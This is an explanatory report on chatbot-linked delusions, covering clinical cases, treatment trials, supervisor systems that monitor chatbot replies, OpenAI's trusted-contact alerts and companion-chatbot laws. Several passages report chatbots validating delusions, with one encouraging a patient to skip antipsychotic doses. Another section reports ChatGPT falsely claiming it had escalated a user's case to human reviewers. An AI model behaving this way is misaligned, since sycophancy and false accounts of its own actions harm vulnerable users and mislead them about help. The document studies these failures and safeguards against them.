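A chatbot may do the most harm by persuading a patient not to take his medication. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission and avoided water in case it dissolved them. His doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed paliperidone, which he started with his parents' support. Six weeks later he had improved only a little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

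A peer-support worker, someone who draws on personal experience of mental illness to help patients, got to know him and learned why. He called the chatbot Noah and said it was the only one who understood him. When he voiced doubts about the tablets, Noah agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. Doctors might otherwise have concluded that paliperidone didn't work for him and tried another drug.

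With his agreement and his parents', the team switched him to injections of the same drug, at first a week apart and then monthly. They presented the injections as a way to avoid deciding about tablets every day, which also left fewer decisions for Noah to influence. Like a relative using LEAP, they acknowledged his relationship with Noah and talked about a specific harm, the danger of stopping medication, rather than arguing about whether Noah was right. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with users and are not sentient clinicians.

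He and the team also wrote a safety plan. He would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short, supervised tasks. An in-person social anxiety group would become his main support. Deleting the history removes material that could restart the loop, but it also destroys evidence a clinician may need later, so somebody should save a copy first if the patient agrees.

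Over about three months his delusions weakened and he went to more groups. He also began to complain that the chatbot had misled him about medication. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that his condition closely tracked how reliably he accepted the injections. This suggests the drug mattered, though a patient who is getting better may also be more willing to accept the injections.

### San Francisco: recovery and relapse

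Of the three patients, only the 26-year-old woman who thought she could reach her dead brother is reported to have needed a second admission for psychosis. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, who treated her at the University of California, San Francisco, describe her case in *You're Not Crazy* (2025). She was a medical professional who took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She began the conversation with ChatGPT after 36 hours without sleep and continued it through another sleepless night. ChatGPT warned her that it could not restore her brother's consciousness, then told her about "digital resurrection tools".

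In hospital, doctors stopped her stimulant and tapered her antidepressant. They tried two antipsychotics before she improved on a third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night when needed. Her delusions were gone when she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it to act as her therapist. Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep because of air travel and the delusions returned. This time she also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She restarted cariprazine in hospital and recovered within three days. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

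By the time she relapsed, ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and they accept that its role may have been more coincidental than causal. In the first episode, however, they think its replies clearly helped to form the delusions.

### What the cases cannot separate

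None of the three reports shows the effect of stopping the chatbot by itself. As the London patient stopped using it, the drugs wore off, he slept and he started olanzapine. The 19-year-old limited his chatbot use at around the same time as he got reliable medication, met a new group of people and had four lessons about AI. In San Francisco, the first recovery came with sleep, an antipsychotic and a break from stimulants, and all three had changed again before the relapse.

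Patients may also have improved with time, since drug-induced psychosis and mania can subside without any change in chatbot use. The reports are also selective, because doctors are more likely to write up a case with a memorable transcript than one in which the family removed the app and saw no difference.

Cases in which chatbot use and treatment did not change together would be more informative. Jim, the sign-maker who kept messaging Grok from his ward, eventually recovered. Anthony Tan's delusions kept growing in hospital, even though he apparently wasn't using ChatGPT there. Neither man's account records his chatbot use closely enough to be conclusive, but together they suggest that patients can sometimes recover without stopping chatbot use immediately, and that stopping is sometimes not enough.

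### Is separation enough?

Dohnány and colleagues compared chatbot loops to shared psychosis, or folie à deux, in which one person usually passes a delusion to another, often someone who defers to them. The two typically live close together and see few other people. Psychiatrists traditionally separate them, then treat the person who had the delusion first and see whether the other gives it up.

The older literature shows that this does not always happen. Gralnick (1942), in *Folie à Deux*, reviewed 103 cases and distinguished four forms:

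- In the **imposed** form, a person without psychosis takes on someone else's delusion and abandons it after separation.
- In the **communicated** form, the second person resists for a long time, then makes the delusion their own and keeps it after separation.
- In the **induced** form, somebody who is already psychotic adopts another patient's delusions as well.
- In the **simultaneous** form, two vulnerable people become ill together.

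Separation alone can be expected to work only in the imposed form, but this is partly true by definition, because recovery after separation helps identify that form. A clinician cannot know at the first meeting which form a patient has. If the belief persists after a period apart, the clinician should treat it as an illness in its own right.

If a man has no earlier illness and his theory depends on a chatbot confirming it every night, his case resembles the imposed form, and a break from the chatbot may be enough. The case of someone with untreated schizophrenia is closer to the induced form, and that person will need more than a break. The categories blur easily. The San Francisco patient, for example, had never been psychotic but had several other risk factors.

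Shared psychosis also differs from the chatbot cases in that a psychiatrist can treat the person who started the delusion, who may then withdraw it, but can't treat a chatbot. And a patient can reach the same chatbot from any borrowed phone. The evidence on shared psychosis consists largely of case reports, which have the same problems of selection and combined treatment as the chatbot cases.

### Stopping, limiting or supervising

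No study has compared a ban on chatbots with milder arrangements. Kahlon and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that restricting chatbot use improves psychiatric outcomes. The last two columns below therefore rest on practical judgement, informed by the three cases.

| Arrangement | Example | Where it fits best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | "No ChatGPT" in the London care plan | Acute mania or psychosis, or a chatbot that is advising against treatment | The patient borrows a device, or suddenly loses his main company |
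| Limit | San Francisco patient's plan to use ChatGPT only for work | Someone with insight who needs the tool | A work question turns into a personal conversation late at night |
| Supervise | Short supervised tasks for the 19-year-old | A younger patient with willing relatives | Relatives become guards, or the patient opens a second account |

Banning chatbot use is the simplest rule and the easiest to check on a ward. A ban makes most sense while the patient cannot judge what the chatbot tells him, and it should have a review date. The clinician should tell him about the ban openly and ask what he will lose. A patient who thinks of the chatbot as a partner or his only friend may grieve for it, so she should ask about suicidal thoughts and arrange human company before the ban starts.

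As sleep and insight return, the plan can move to limited or supervised chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues favour structured limits along with better sleep, less substance use and more human support. Limits should cover subjects as well as hours. The San Francisco patient's trouble came from conversations about her brother and from using ChatGPT as a therapist, and a 30-minute daily limit would still have allowed both. A more useful agreement might allow emails and recipes but exclude the old belief, the diagnosis and any decision about medication.

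Supervision lets a patient practice using the chatbot safely, which total avoidance does not. But it takes other people's time, and a 19-year-old may accept it from his parents more readily than a 45-year-old would from his wife. If the patient starts hiding conversations or sleeping less, he and the clinician can return to a stricter rule they agreed on in advance.

### Trials of therapy and family intervention

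The strongest evidence for treating the delusion itself comes from patients whose illness was not specifically related to chatbots. In *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme) with befriending*, Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 130 people with persistent persecutory delusions to one of the two treatments, each lasting about 20 sessions over six months. In the Feeling Safe Programme, patients worked on problems that maintain a sense of threat, such as poor sleep and worry, and tested their fears by going into situations they had avoided. In befriending, a therapist chatted with them, mostly about neutral subjects.

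At the end of treatment, patients in the programme were 10.7 percentage points less convinced of their delusions than patients in the befriending group. The plausible range was 1.6 to 19.8 points, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. Befriending took a similar amount of time, so friendly attention alone is unlikely to explain the difference. That matters for people in a loop, who have often already had a lot of friendly attention from the chatbot.

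Other trials are less encouraging. Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues (2014) pooled many of them in *Cognitive-behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia*. The average benefit for delusions and hallucinations was small, at 0.25 standard deviations, and only 0.08 in trials where the assessors did not know who had received therapy.

Family intervention has stronger evidence, but that evidence is for preventing relapse, not for removing a delusion. Over a series of sessions, relatives typically learn about the illness and practise solving problems and talking without hostility. The Cochrane review *Family intervention for schizophrenia* (Pharoah, Mari and colleagues, 2010) combined 32 randomised trials with 2,981 participants. Relapse was 0.55 times as likely with family intervention as in the comparison groups. About seven families had to take part to prevent one relapse. Many of the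 trials were poorly conducted or reported, so the true effect may be smaller.

None of this evidence comes from chatbot-linked cases. The Feeling Safe trial concerned persecutory delusions, whereas many people in chatbot loops believe they have made a discovery or been given a mission. Helping them feel safer is not enough to treat such a belief. The therapists in these trials also did not have to plan for a chatbot that could rebut each session's ideas. Family work seems easier to adapt. Relatives already watch for lost sleep and withdrawal, and a clinician can help them agree on one response to the chatbot use, so that one parent does not take the laptop away while the other gives it back.

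### Guidance and plans for next time

The guidance published in 2026 concentrates on asking patients about chatbots. In June, the American Psychological Association issued a guide that tells patients to verify advice from AI and limit their use of it so that it doesn't displace sleep, work or company, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). The guide is general advice to the public, not a protocol for treating delusions. The researchers who tested ChatGPT on psychotic messages want clinicians to routinely ask about chatbots, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations*. At the end of August, Kahlon and colleagues were still calling for formal guidance from professional societies.

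The most detailed proposal for patients who have recovered comes from Hamilton Morrin, co-author of the London case report, and his colleagues. They first set it out in a 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design?*, and *The Lancet Psychiatry* published it in 2026 as *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*. They propose four safeguards: personal instructions for the chatbot, reflective check-ins, digital advance statements and ways to escalate a concern. In an advance statement, patients record while they are well how they want others to respond if they become ill again.

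*How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes the preprint's digital safety plan, which combines these ideas. The patient writes the plan, ideally with a clinician, and gives parts of it to the chatbot as standing instructions. The plan lists the themes of the patient's earlier delusions and the first signs of a relapse, and allows the chatbot to intervene gently if these reappear. Patients can also write a message to their future selves for the chatbot to show them when they seem to be losing touch with reality.

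The man with the gravity theory might write: "If I mention the space agency and say I've been up all night, stop discussing physics and tell me to ring my sister." This gives the chatbot a record of his judgement from before the relapse. He may also find it harder to dismiss his own words than a standard warning.

The plan's obvious weakness is that it relies on the kind of system that helped sustain the delusion. The chatbot may miss the signs, or follow the instruction once and then drift back into the conversation. In a relapse, the man could delete the instructions or open another product that doesn't have them. A chatbot that stores a list of old delusions in its memory may also bring them up at the wrong moment. His sister and his doctor should therefore each have a paper copy of the plan that lists whom to call and who may take the laptop. Morrin and colleagues call for urgent trials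 of their safeguards, designed with patients and clinicians.

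## Building outside checks into the chatbot product

The digital safety plan that Morrin and colleagues propose relies on the chatbot to notice a relapse. A company can instead give that job to a supervisor system, a separate AI model that reads the conversation and can block or rewrite a reply, warn the user or alert another person. It can monitor conversations at any hour, including those of users whose friends haven't noticed anything wrong. Researchers have tested these systems mostly on invented conversations, so there is some evidence about what they detect but very little about whether they help people.

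### How a supervisor system works

Suppose the man with the gravity theory asks whether anyone has proposed it before, and the chatbot drafts a reply that calls his framework original. A supervisor system might then work as follows:

1. The product sends the supervisor his message and the draft reply. It may also send the whole conversation, which costs more and takes longer but makes gradual changes visible.
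2. The supervisor compares the text with written definitions of problems. Some concern the user, such as talk of suicide. Others concern the chatbot, such as a claim to be conscious or lavish praise for an untested idea.
3. The supervisor returns a yes or a no, or a score that the product compares with a threshold. The product may ask several times and count the votes.
4. The product either shows the reply or intervenes.

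A separate model has an advantage here because it didn't write any of the earlier messages. Gemini helped to build Lee's delusion but criticised its own replies once Nicholls and colleagues asked it to evaluate them, which is the only task a supervisor has. Companies can't count on the next chatbot to make a supervisor unnecessary, because Moore and colleagues found no steady improvement in newer models, larger models or models that reason at length before they answer.

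The supervisor still doesn't provide a full outside view. Its only input is what the user and the chatbot have written, and it may run on the same kind of model as the chatbot.

The table compares what a product can do once the supervisor raises an alarm. The entries are practical judgements, since the studies below did not compare these actions.

| Action | What the man would notice | Cost of a false alarm | How it can fail when the alarm is right |
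|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the reply | A soberer answer that calls the theory untested | A duller or less useful answer | He never learns that the earlier praise was unreliable |
| Warn the user | A notice that the chatbot may be overpraising him | A moment's annoyance | He asks the chatbot about the notice, and it explains the notice away |
| End the chat | A message that the conversation is closed | Lost work | He opens another chat, or concludes that someone is suppressing his discovery |
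| Alert a person | A text message to his sister | Lost privacy and a frightened sister | She doesn't know what to do, or he has removed her as a contact |

### Three designs and their tests

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a supervisor made by giving an ordinary language model written instructions. SHIELD reads a user's message and the chatbot's reply, then either lets the exchange pass or writes a warning. It checks for five problems: encouraging over-attachment, crossing boundaries, joining in abusive roleplay, manipulating the user into staying, and discouraging human company. Because it doesn't check for delusion, SHIELD is better suited to loops of dependence than to delusional spirals.

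The team put 100 test prompts to five chatbots, which gave 498 usable exchanges. One of the researchers, who has worked as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of these, so its sensitivity (the share of real problems a test detects) was 59.4%. It also flagged 22 of 433 appropriate exchanges, so its specificity (the share of harmless cases a test lets through) was 94.9%. More than half of the false alarms came from exchanges with Google's Gemma 3 1B, a very small chatbot.

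Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2% of exchanges. They counted every flagged reply as removed, but SHIELD actually outputs a warning, which a user might ignore.

SHIELD's sensitivity was 59.4% when its instructions defined each problem and 29.7% when they only named it. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to screen for unsafe content, detected none of the 64 problems, presumably because its training covered more obvious harms. Each test conversation was a single message and reply, so the tests couldn't show whether SHIELD would recognise a loop that builds up over weeks.

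*AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) describes an "AI chaperone" designed to detect parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a persona. After every message, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reads the entire conversation and judges five separate times whether it has become parasocial. If all five judgements agree that it has, the product ends the conversation or rephrases the reply.

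Claude also wrote the 30 test conversations, each 20 messages long. Ten were parasocial, ten were sycophantic without being parasocial, and ten were neither. The rule for counting votes mattered a great deal:

| Votes needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Sycophantic ones blocked by mistake | Ordinary ones blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
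| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A perfect score on so few conversations doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. A system that wrongly blocked 14% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. The conversations were probably also too easy. Real attachments usually start with ordinary tasks, such as homework or a spreadsheet, but one of the parasocial conversations in the test opened with a user telling the chatbot, "You're the only source I trust now." The chaperone blocked the parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages.

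Rath and colleagues count a blocked sycophantic conversation as an error, but they also say that stopping sycophancy would be useful in itself. Stopping it might have been the most useful thing a supervisor could do for someone like Allan Brooks. A company trying to prevent delusional spirals might therefore choose a looser rule for intervening, as long as the product only rephrased the reply and left the conversation open.

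*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoGuard, a system that reads the conversation every three turns and sends private advice to the chatbot, never to the user. One module looks for distress, another looks for distorted reasoning, and a third suggests how to steer the conversation. A manager module condenses their findings into a short note for the chatbot, which can then soften what it says while staying in character.

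Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate people with depression, delusions or psychosis. The simulated patients talked to popular characters on Character.AI and filled in psychiatric questionnaires before and after. Without EmoGuard, scores for delusional thinking rose in more than 90% of conversations. The results with EmoGuard cover only depression. The share of simulated patients whose depression became significantly worse fell from 9.4% to zero with one character, a domineering chief executive, and from 4.2% to zero with another, a man possessed by a demon.

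Those starting figures are oddly low. The team picked these two characters because they had made 29.2% and 8.3% of the simulated patients significantly worse in the earlier round of tests. Both rates had dropped by about half or more before EmoGuard did anything. Some drop is normal when researchers select the worst results and measure again, but one this large suggests that the rates vary too much from run to run to show how well EmoGuard works.

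None of these three tests involved a human user. In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues tested chatbots on real conversations. Those conversations would also be a harder and more relevant test for a supervisor.

A company also has to choose which model supervises the chatbot, and *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on only one. The study simulated 800 conversations with users who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot, then had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 rate how far each chatbot had encouraged the attachment. The two judges ranked the conversations similarly (a correlation of 0.80) but reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, largely because they used the low end of the scale differently. If alarms are triggered above a fixed score, switching to a different supervising model could therefore produce many more or many fewer of them,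 even if users' conversations had not changed.

### Why most alarms would be false

Because few users are in trouble, a supervisor faces the same problem of false alarms as OpenAI's detector. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, a million weekly users would include 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a supervisor has a specificity of 95%, it wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

false alarms = 999,300 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000

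If it also detected all 700 affected people, only about one alarm in 72 would be genuine.

SHIELD's own figures give a slightly worse result. With a sensitivity of 59.4%, it would find 416 of the 700 and miss 284, and with a specificity of 94.9%, it would raise about 51,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. In Ben-Zion and colleagues' test, 63% of the same detector's alarms were right, only because real problems were much more common there, with nearly 13% of the replies being inappropriate.

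This calculation treats SHIELD's figures as if they described people, although they describe single exchanges. Someone who has 20 exchanges in a week gives the supervisor 20 chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.949²⁰ ≈ 0.65

About 650,000 of the million users would then get at least one false alarm in a week. In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users. A novelist who writes vampire romances with the chatbot might set one off every evening, while an accountant might never do so. The share of users who get a false alarm in a week is therefore probably between 5% and 65%.

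Having more exchanges to check can also help the supervisor, because a loop is a pattern over time. If the product acted only after the supervisor had flagged at least five of a user's 20 exchanges, and errors were independent, it would wrongly act on about 0.3% of unaffected users, or 2,800 people in the million. Someone deep in a loop would probably reach five flags quickly. But waiting for five flags would delay the response to someone whose crisis begins and ends in one night, so talk of suicide needs a separate rule that acts on a single message.

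A second check also removes many false alarms. The rows below start from the million users with one exchange each. The last row assumes that human reviewers recognise 90% of genuine cases and clear 99% of the others. These rates are guesses and may be too optimistic.

| Checks | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share that is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD alone | 416 | 51,000 | 0.8% |
| SHIELD, then another automated check just as accurate | 247 | 2,600 | 9% |
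| SHIELD, then human reviewers | 374 | 510 | 42% |

The figures in the second row are optimistic because they treat the two checks' mistakes as unrelated. Running the same model again, as the chaperone does, cancels out random variation in its answers but not any bias that affects every reading. A different company's model might share less of that bias. The automated check also misses 169 of the 416 people SHIELD found.

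Under these assumptions, human reviewers do better but cost a lot more. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing SHIELD's output would take about 107 full-time staff per million users, or about 86,000 for a service with 800 million weekly users. If the other automated check were the first stage, reviewers would see only a small fraction of the alarms, and about 4,700 staff would be enough. A company that uses human review therefore needs a first stage that raises far fewer alarms than SHIELD did, which usually means missing more people.

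A milder response makes false alarms easier to accept. An intervention is worthwhile if:

benefit to each affected person × genuine alarms > harm to each unaffected person × false alarms

SHIELD alone raises about 123 false alarms for each genuine one. Suggesting a break to 123 people who don't need one may be acceptable if the suggestion has a reasonable chance of helping the one who does. Telling 123 families that a relative may be in danger would be much harder to justify. With human review the ratio falls to about 1.4 to one, and alerting a relative becomes defensible. It makes sense for a product to start with a sober reply or a short notice and to involve another person only after several checks agree.

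### The report that ChatGPT never filed

Detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what Steven Adler found when he read Allan Brooks's whole conversation with the chatbot. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety research.

After Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he tried to report ChatGPT's behaviour to OpenAI so the company could fix it for other users. ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked for proof, Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT Driving User Into Severe Mental Breakdown*, the chatbot said that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. It repeatedly told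 him that human reviewers would see the case.

None of this was true. ChatGPT could not start a human review and had no access to the system that flags conversations for the company. Adler knew how these systems worked, but ChatGPT was so insistent that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained the ability since he left. The company confirmed that it had not. A false claim like this can do more harm than an honest "I can't do that", because a user who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it.

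Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation, but this human check also failed. Adler found that the replies were mostly generic or beside the point. Staff advised Brooks on personalisation settings and did not pass his case to the company's Trust and Safety team.

OpenAI also had classifiers, small programs that sort text into categories, which could have detected that ChatGPT was validating Brooks far too much. Adler told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The company had something like the detection part of a supervisor system, but it led to no warning or review.

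Adler recommends that companies use the safety tools they already have, train support staff to handle such reports, and nudge users to end long sessions and start fresh chats. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* also lists his recommendations that chatbots ask fewer follow-up questions and that companies be honest about what their models can do. The fresh-chat nudge is easy to add but will do less in a product that remembers earlier chats.

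OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, for instance by directing people to professional help and encouraging breaks. Adler's analysis covers one man's conversation, so it can't show how often ChatGPT made such false promises or how often support staff missed a serious report.

### What OpenAI runs now

OpenAI's current measures include the link to another human being that Brooks lacked, though only for one kind of danger. In May 2026 the company began to offer a trusted contact, a person whom the user names in advance to be alerted if the service detects serious risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

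1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
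4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to talk about it. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

The procedure follows the order that the base-rate calculation supports: an automated check, then a mild response to the user, then a human decision before anyone else hears about it. The suggested opening lines are sensible, since people who are ashamed often don't know how to begin.

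The main limitation of the trusted contact feature is that it covers only self-harm. Brooks, Chad Nicholls and James all lost weeks or months to false beliefs, and nothing in their published accounts would clearly have set off an alert. Alexander Taylor's case is harder to classify. According to Nolan, Taylor told ChatGPT on the day he died that he planned to "spill blood" and provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT's first replies seemed to encourage him, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help. Those filters worked only inside the conversation. The feature might have alerted a trusted contact to such a plan, but it did not exist until a year later.

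The user must also have set the feature up beforehand and can remove the contact at any time. A man who has come to believe that his family is plotting against him may remove his sister. The best time to choose a contact is therefore while he is well, perhaps as part of a written safety plan he makes with his doctor. The sister would also need to know what to do with an alert. Rather than opening with "ChatGPT says you're suicidal", she could ring and ask how he is, then ask him directly whether he has thought of killing himself.

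OpenAI lists several other measures. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. ChatGPT gives users the numbers of local crisis lines and refuses to explain how to commit suicide. It may also suggest a break after long use. Of these measures, the break suggestion suits delusional spirals best, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a delusion. But a user who thinks he has three days to save the world's computers will probably dismiss it.

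There are hardly any data on whether these checks work. The announcement of the trusted contact gives no trial results or other evidence that alerts prevent harm. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the replies that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This measures the chatbot's replies against the company's own standard, and users could still be doing just as badly. Raicu notes that Adler has called on technology companies to disclose more. For the trusted contact, the most useful disclosures would be the number of alerts, the share that reviewers rejected and what contacts found when they checked in.

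### What the law requires in California and New York

Both states have passed laws on companion chatbots that focus on suicide. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal and self-harm content. Companies must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

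New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users of any age that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

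As enacted, neither law requires a company to detect delusions, interrupt a delusional spiral or alert a relative. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human is also little help to someone who believes a machine has come to life, since he already knows it is a machine. Both laws define companions by their capacity for a human-like relationship, so it is arguable whether they cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. US states have asked more of companies than these laws do, demanding safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs", according to Moore and colleagues.

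Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that regulators could set performance standards for supervisors, such as requiring a system to halve inappropriate content while leaving 90% of appropriate content alone. They think regulation may be necessary because many companies that make companion chatbots profit from engagement and have little reason to interrupt it. The 90% figure would be reasonable for rewritten replies, but for alerts it would permit about 100,000 mistakes per million harmless exchanges. A sensible standard would therefore set a separate limit for each kind of intervention.

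### Privacy and the right to odd beliefs

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a supervisor system adds another reader. An automated check intrudes less than human review, because the company's computers already process every message. With human review, a false alarm may lead a stranger to read about someone's marriage or illness. OpenAI limits what the trusted contact learns, and the user has consented to the alert by naming that person. These measures address privacy worries about the contact well, but they do less about the reviewers, who have to see enough of the situation to judge it.

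Users who know that certain words may trigger an alert might also avoid those words. A teenager whose parents are causing the distress has particular reason to keep quiet. Defenders of alerts usually reply that private conversations with a chatbot can also be dangerous, as the suicides linked to such conversations suggest. Both concerns are reasonable, and letting users choose who is alerted partly addresses them. An adult can name a friend instead of a parent, but a teenager with a linked account may not have that choice.

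Privacy also limits how much a supervisor can store about a user. A supervisor could have applied a stricter rule when Michael Lines logged back in if it had kept a record of his crisis, which Ars Technica describes. But the company would then hold a record that a customer had been delusional and suicidal, which many people would not want. The company could ask users, once they have recovered, whether they want this protection.

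The autonomy objection is that adults are entitled to strange beliefs and intense attachments. A company that monitors for delusions has to decide which beliefs are delusional, and religious converts, political dissidents and amateur physicists have reason to worry about its decisions. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that society has not agreed on proper boundaries for AI companions, and that their own definitions came from a mostly male, European team of psychiatrists and neuroscientists.

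A supervisor can avoid much of this problem by checking the chatbot's replies rather than the user's beliefs. It can detect that the chatbot has called an untested idea a historic breakthrough, or claimed to file a report it can't file, without deciding whether gravity is a vibration. A company that corrects such replies is fixing its own product, and the man remains free to believe in his theory. Suicide alerts do involve judging the user, which is one more reason to require consent and human review for them.

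Users may resent even a change in the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, the model behind many of the known spirals, but reversed the decision after users protested. It then redirected sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and according to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, people hated that too. Some of them had probably never been in danger and had lost a conversational partner they valued. Telling the user when a supervisor has changed a reply, and why, would at least be honest. EmoGuard's private notes to the chatbot disrupt the conversation less, but if a suspicious user finds out about them, they will confirm the suspicion that a hidden system was steering the conversation.

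If a product interrupts too often, users can also go elsewhere. They can run small open models at home with no supervisor, and such models did worst in the tests by Aquilina and colleagues. A company that ends chats at the first sign of trouble may have fewer incidents on its service while some of its most vulnerable users move to a worse one.

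## Peer support and staying out

People who come out of a loop still have the chatbot on their phones. They often have less company than before, and some miss the chatbot. Etienne Brisson's uncle, a divorced accountant in his fifties, now accepts that the AI companion he called AlisS was not sentient. Brisson told The Hustle that his uncle still feels ashamed and empty, and perhaps wishes it had been real.

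The best-known help for people in this position is the support group run by Brisson's Human Line Project. Almost everything published about the group comes from journalists' interviews with its founders, moderators and members. Researchers have more systematically studied people who depend on a chatbot without being deluded, but that research also relies on users' self-reports.

### From a web form to a support group

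Brisson was a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec when his uncle spent three weeks in hospital in 2025. He found hardly any help for families, so he put a form online where people could describe similar experiences, and he wrote to people who had posted about them on Reddit. According to NPR, the US public radio network, he messaged about 25 people in the first week, and around ten replied, reporting six deaths or hospital admissions between them. He was looking for people in trouble, so these numbers don't show how common such outcomes are.

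The group began as a Reddit chat among four people, including Allan Brooks and Dex. When the chat became unwieldy, they moved to Discord, which has text channels and group calls. Futurism counted just over two dozen active members in July 2025, and Harrison Dupré later reported nearly 200. In 2026, CBS News' *These people turned to ChatGPT for information* put the total at over 300, including a separate group for friends and relatives. The Hustle reports about 400 members, with about 20 people attending the meetings each week.

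In the early days, members spent much of their time reading chat transcripts and learning how language models work. The group now mainly offers peer support, which the moderators say does not replace therapy. VICE's *The Human Line Project Is Basically AA for People Addicted to AI* compares the group to Alcoholics Anonymous because it has little hierarchy and members share only if they want to. But the group does not demand abstinence. Brisson told Futurism that the group isn't against AI, and Micky Small, one of the moderators, still uses chatbots.

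### What the rules are for

At first the group was easy to join. Several times, someone still deep in a crisis joined and posted long texts, often written by a chatbot, about a delusion, or argued with other members that the fantasy was real. Members who had only just stopped believing were then reading the same kind of writing that had drawn them in.

Moderators now meet applicants on a video call before letting them into the Discord server. A chatbot can write a convincing application, but on a call the applicant has to do the talking. A moderator may also notice if someone is exhausted, agitated or still trying to win converts.

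New members then write an introduction explaining why they have come. Harrison Dupré reports that this quickly shows people how much their stories have in common. Some newcomers read other people's introductions for days before saying anything, or join a meeting with their camera and microphone off. This lets them change their minds without having to admit it in front of anyone.

The group holds four online meetings a week. People who have been through a loop and their relatives have separate weekly calls and text channels because they often need different things, and everyone can join a general weekly call. Someone who has recently come out of a loop may want to go over the delusion in detail, including what the chatbot's special words meant and whether any of the work was real. Dex told NPR that the hardest situation is when such a person still speaks "in reverence" about a particular chatbot.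 Hearing this can be very painful for a husband whose wife left him over similar beliefs.

Most other channels are open both to people who have been in a loop and to relatives. James says that hearing from relatives shows him where his own loop could have led. Relatives learn how important and understood the person in the loop felt, which made Dex wonder whether he had failed to make his wife feel that way.

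The screening keeps out some of the people whose beliefs are strongest. They still depend on relatives and doctors, or on a moderator willing to answer their emails.

### What members think helps

Members most often say it helped to discover that their supposedly unique story had happened to other people. One newer member told The National (*AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis*, 2025) that he sees others "doing the same stuff I was doing six months ago". James and Chad Nicholls recognised themselves in news reports about a single man. A group with hundreds of stories gives a newcomer a better chance of finding one he can't dismiss as different from his own. Members have also compared vocabulary and found that words such as "recursion", "sigil" and "flamebearer" appear in the chats of people who have never met.

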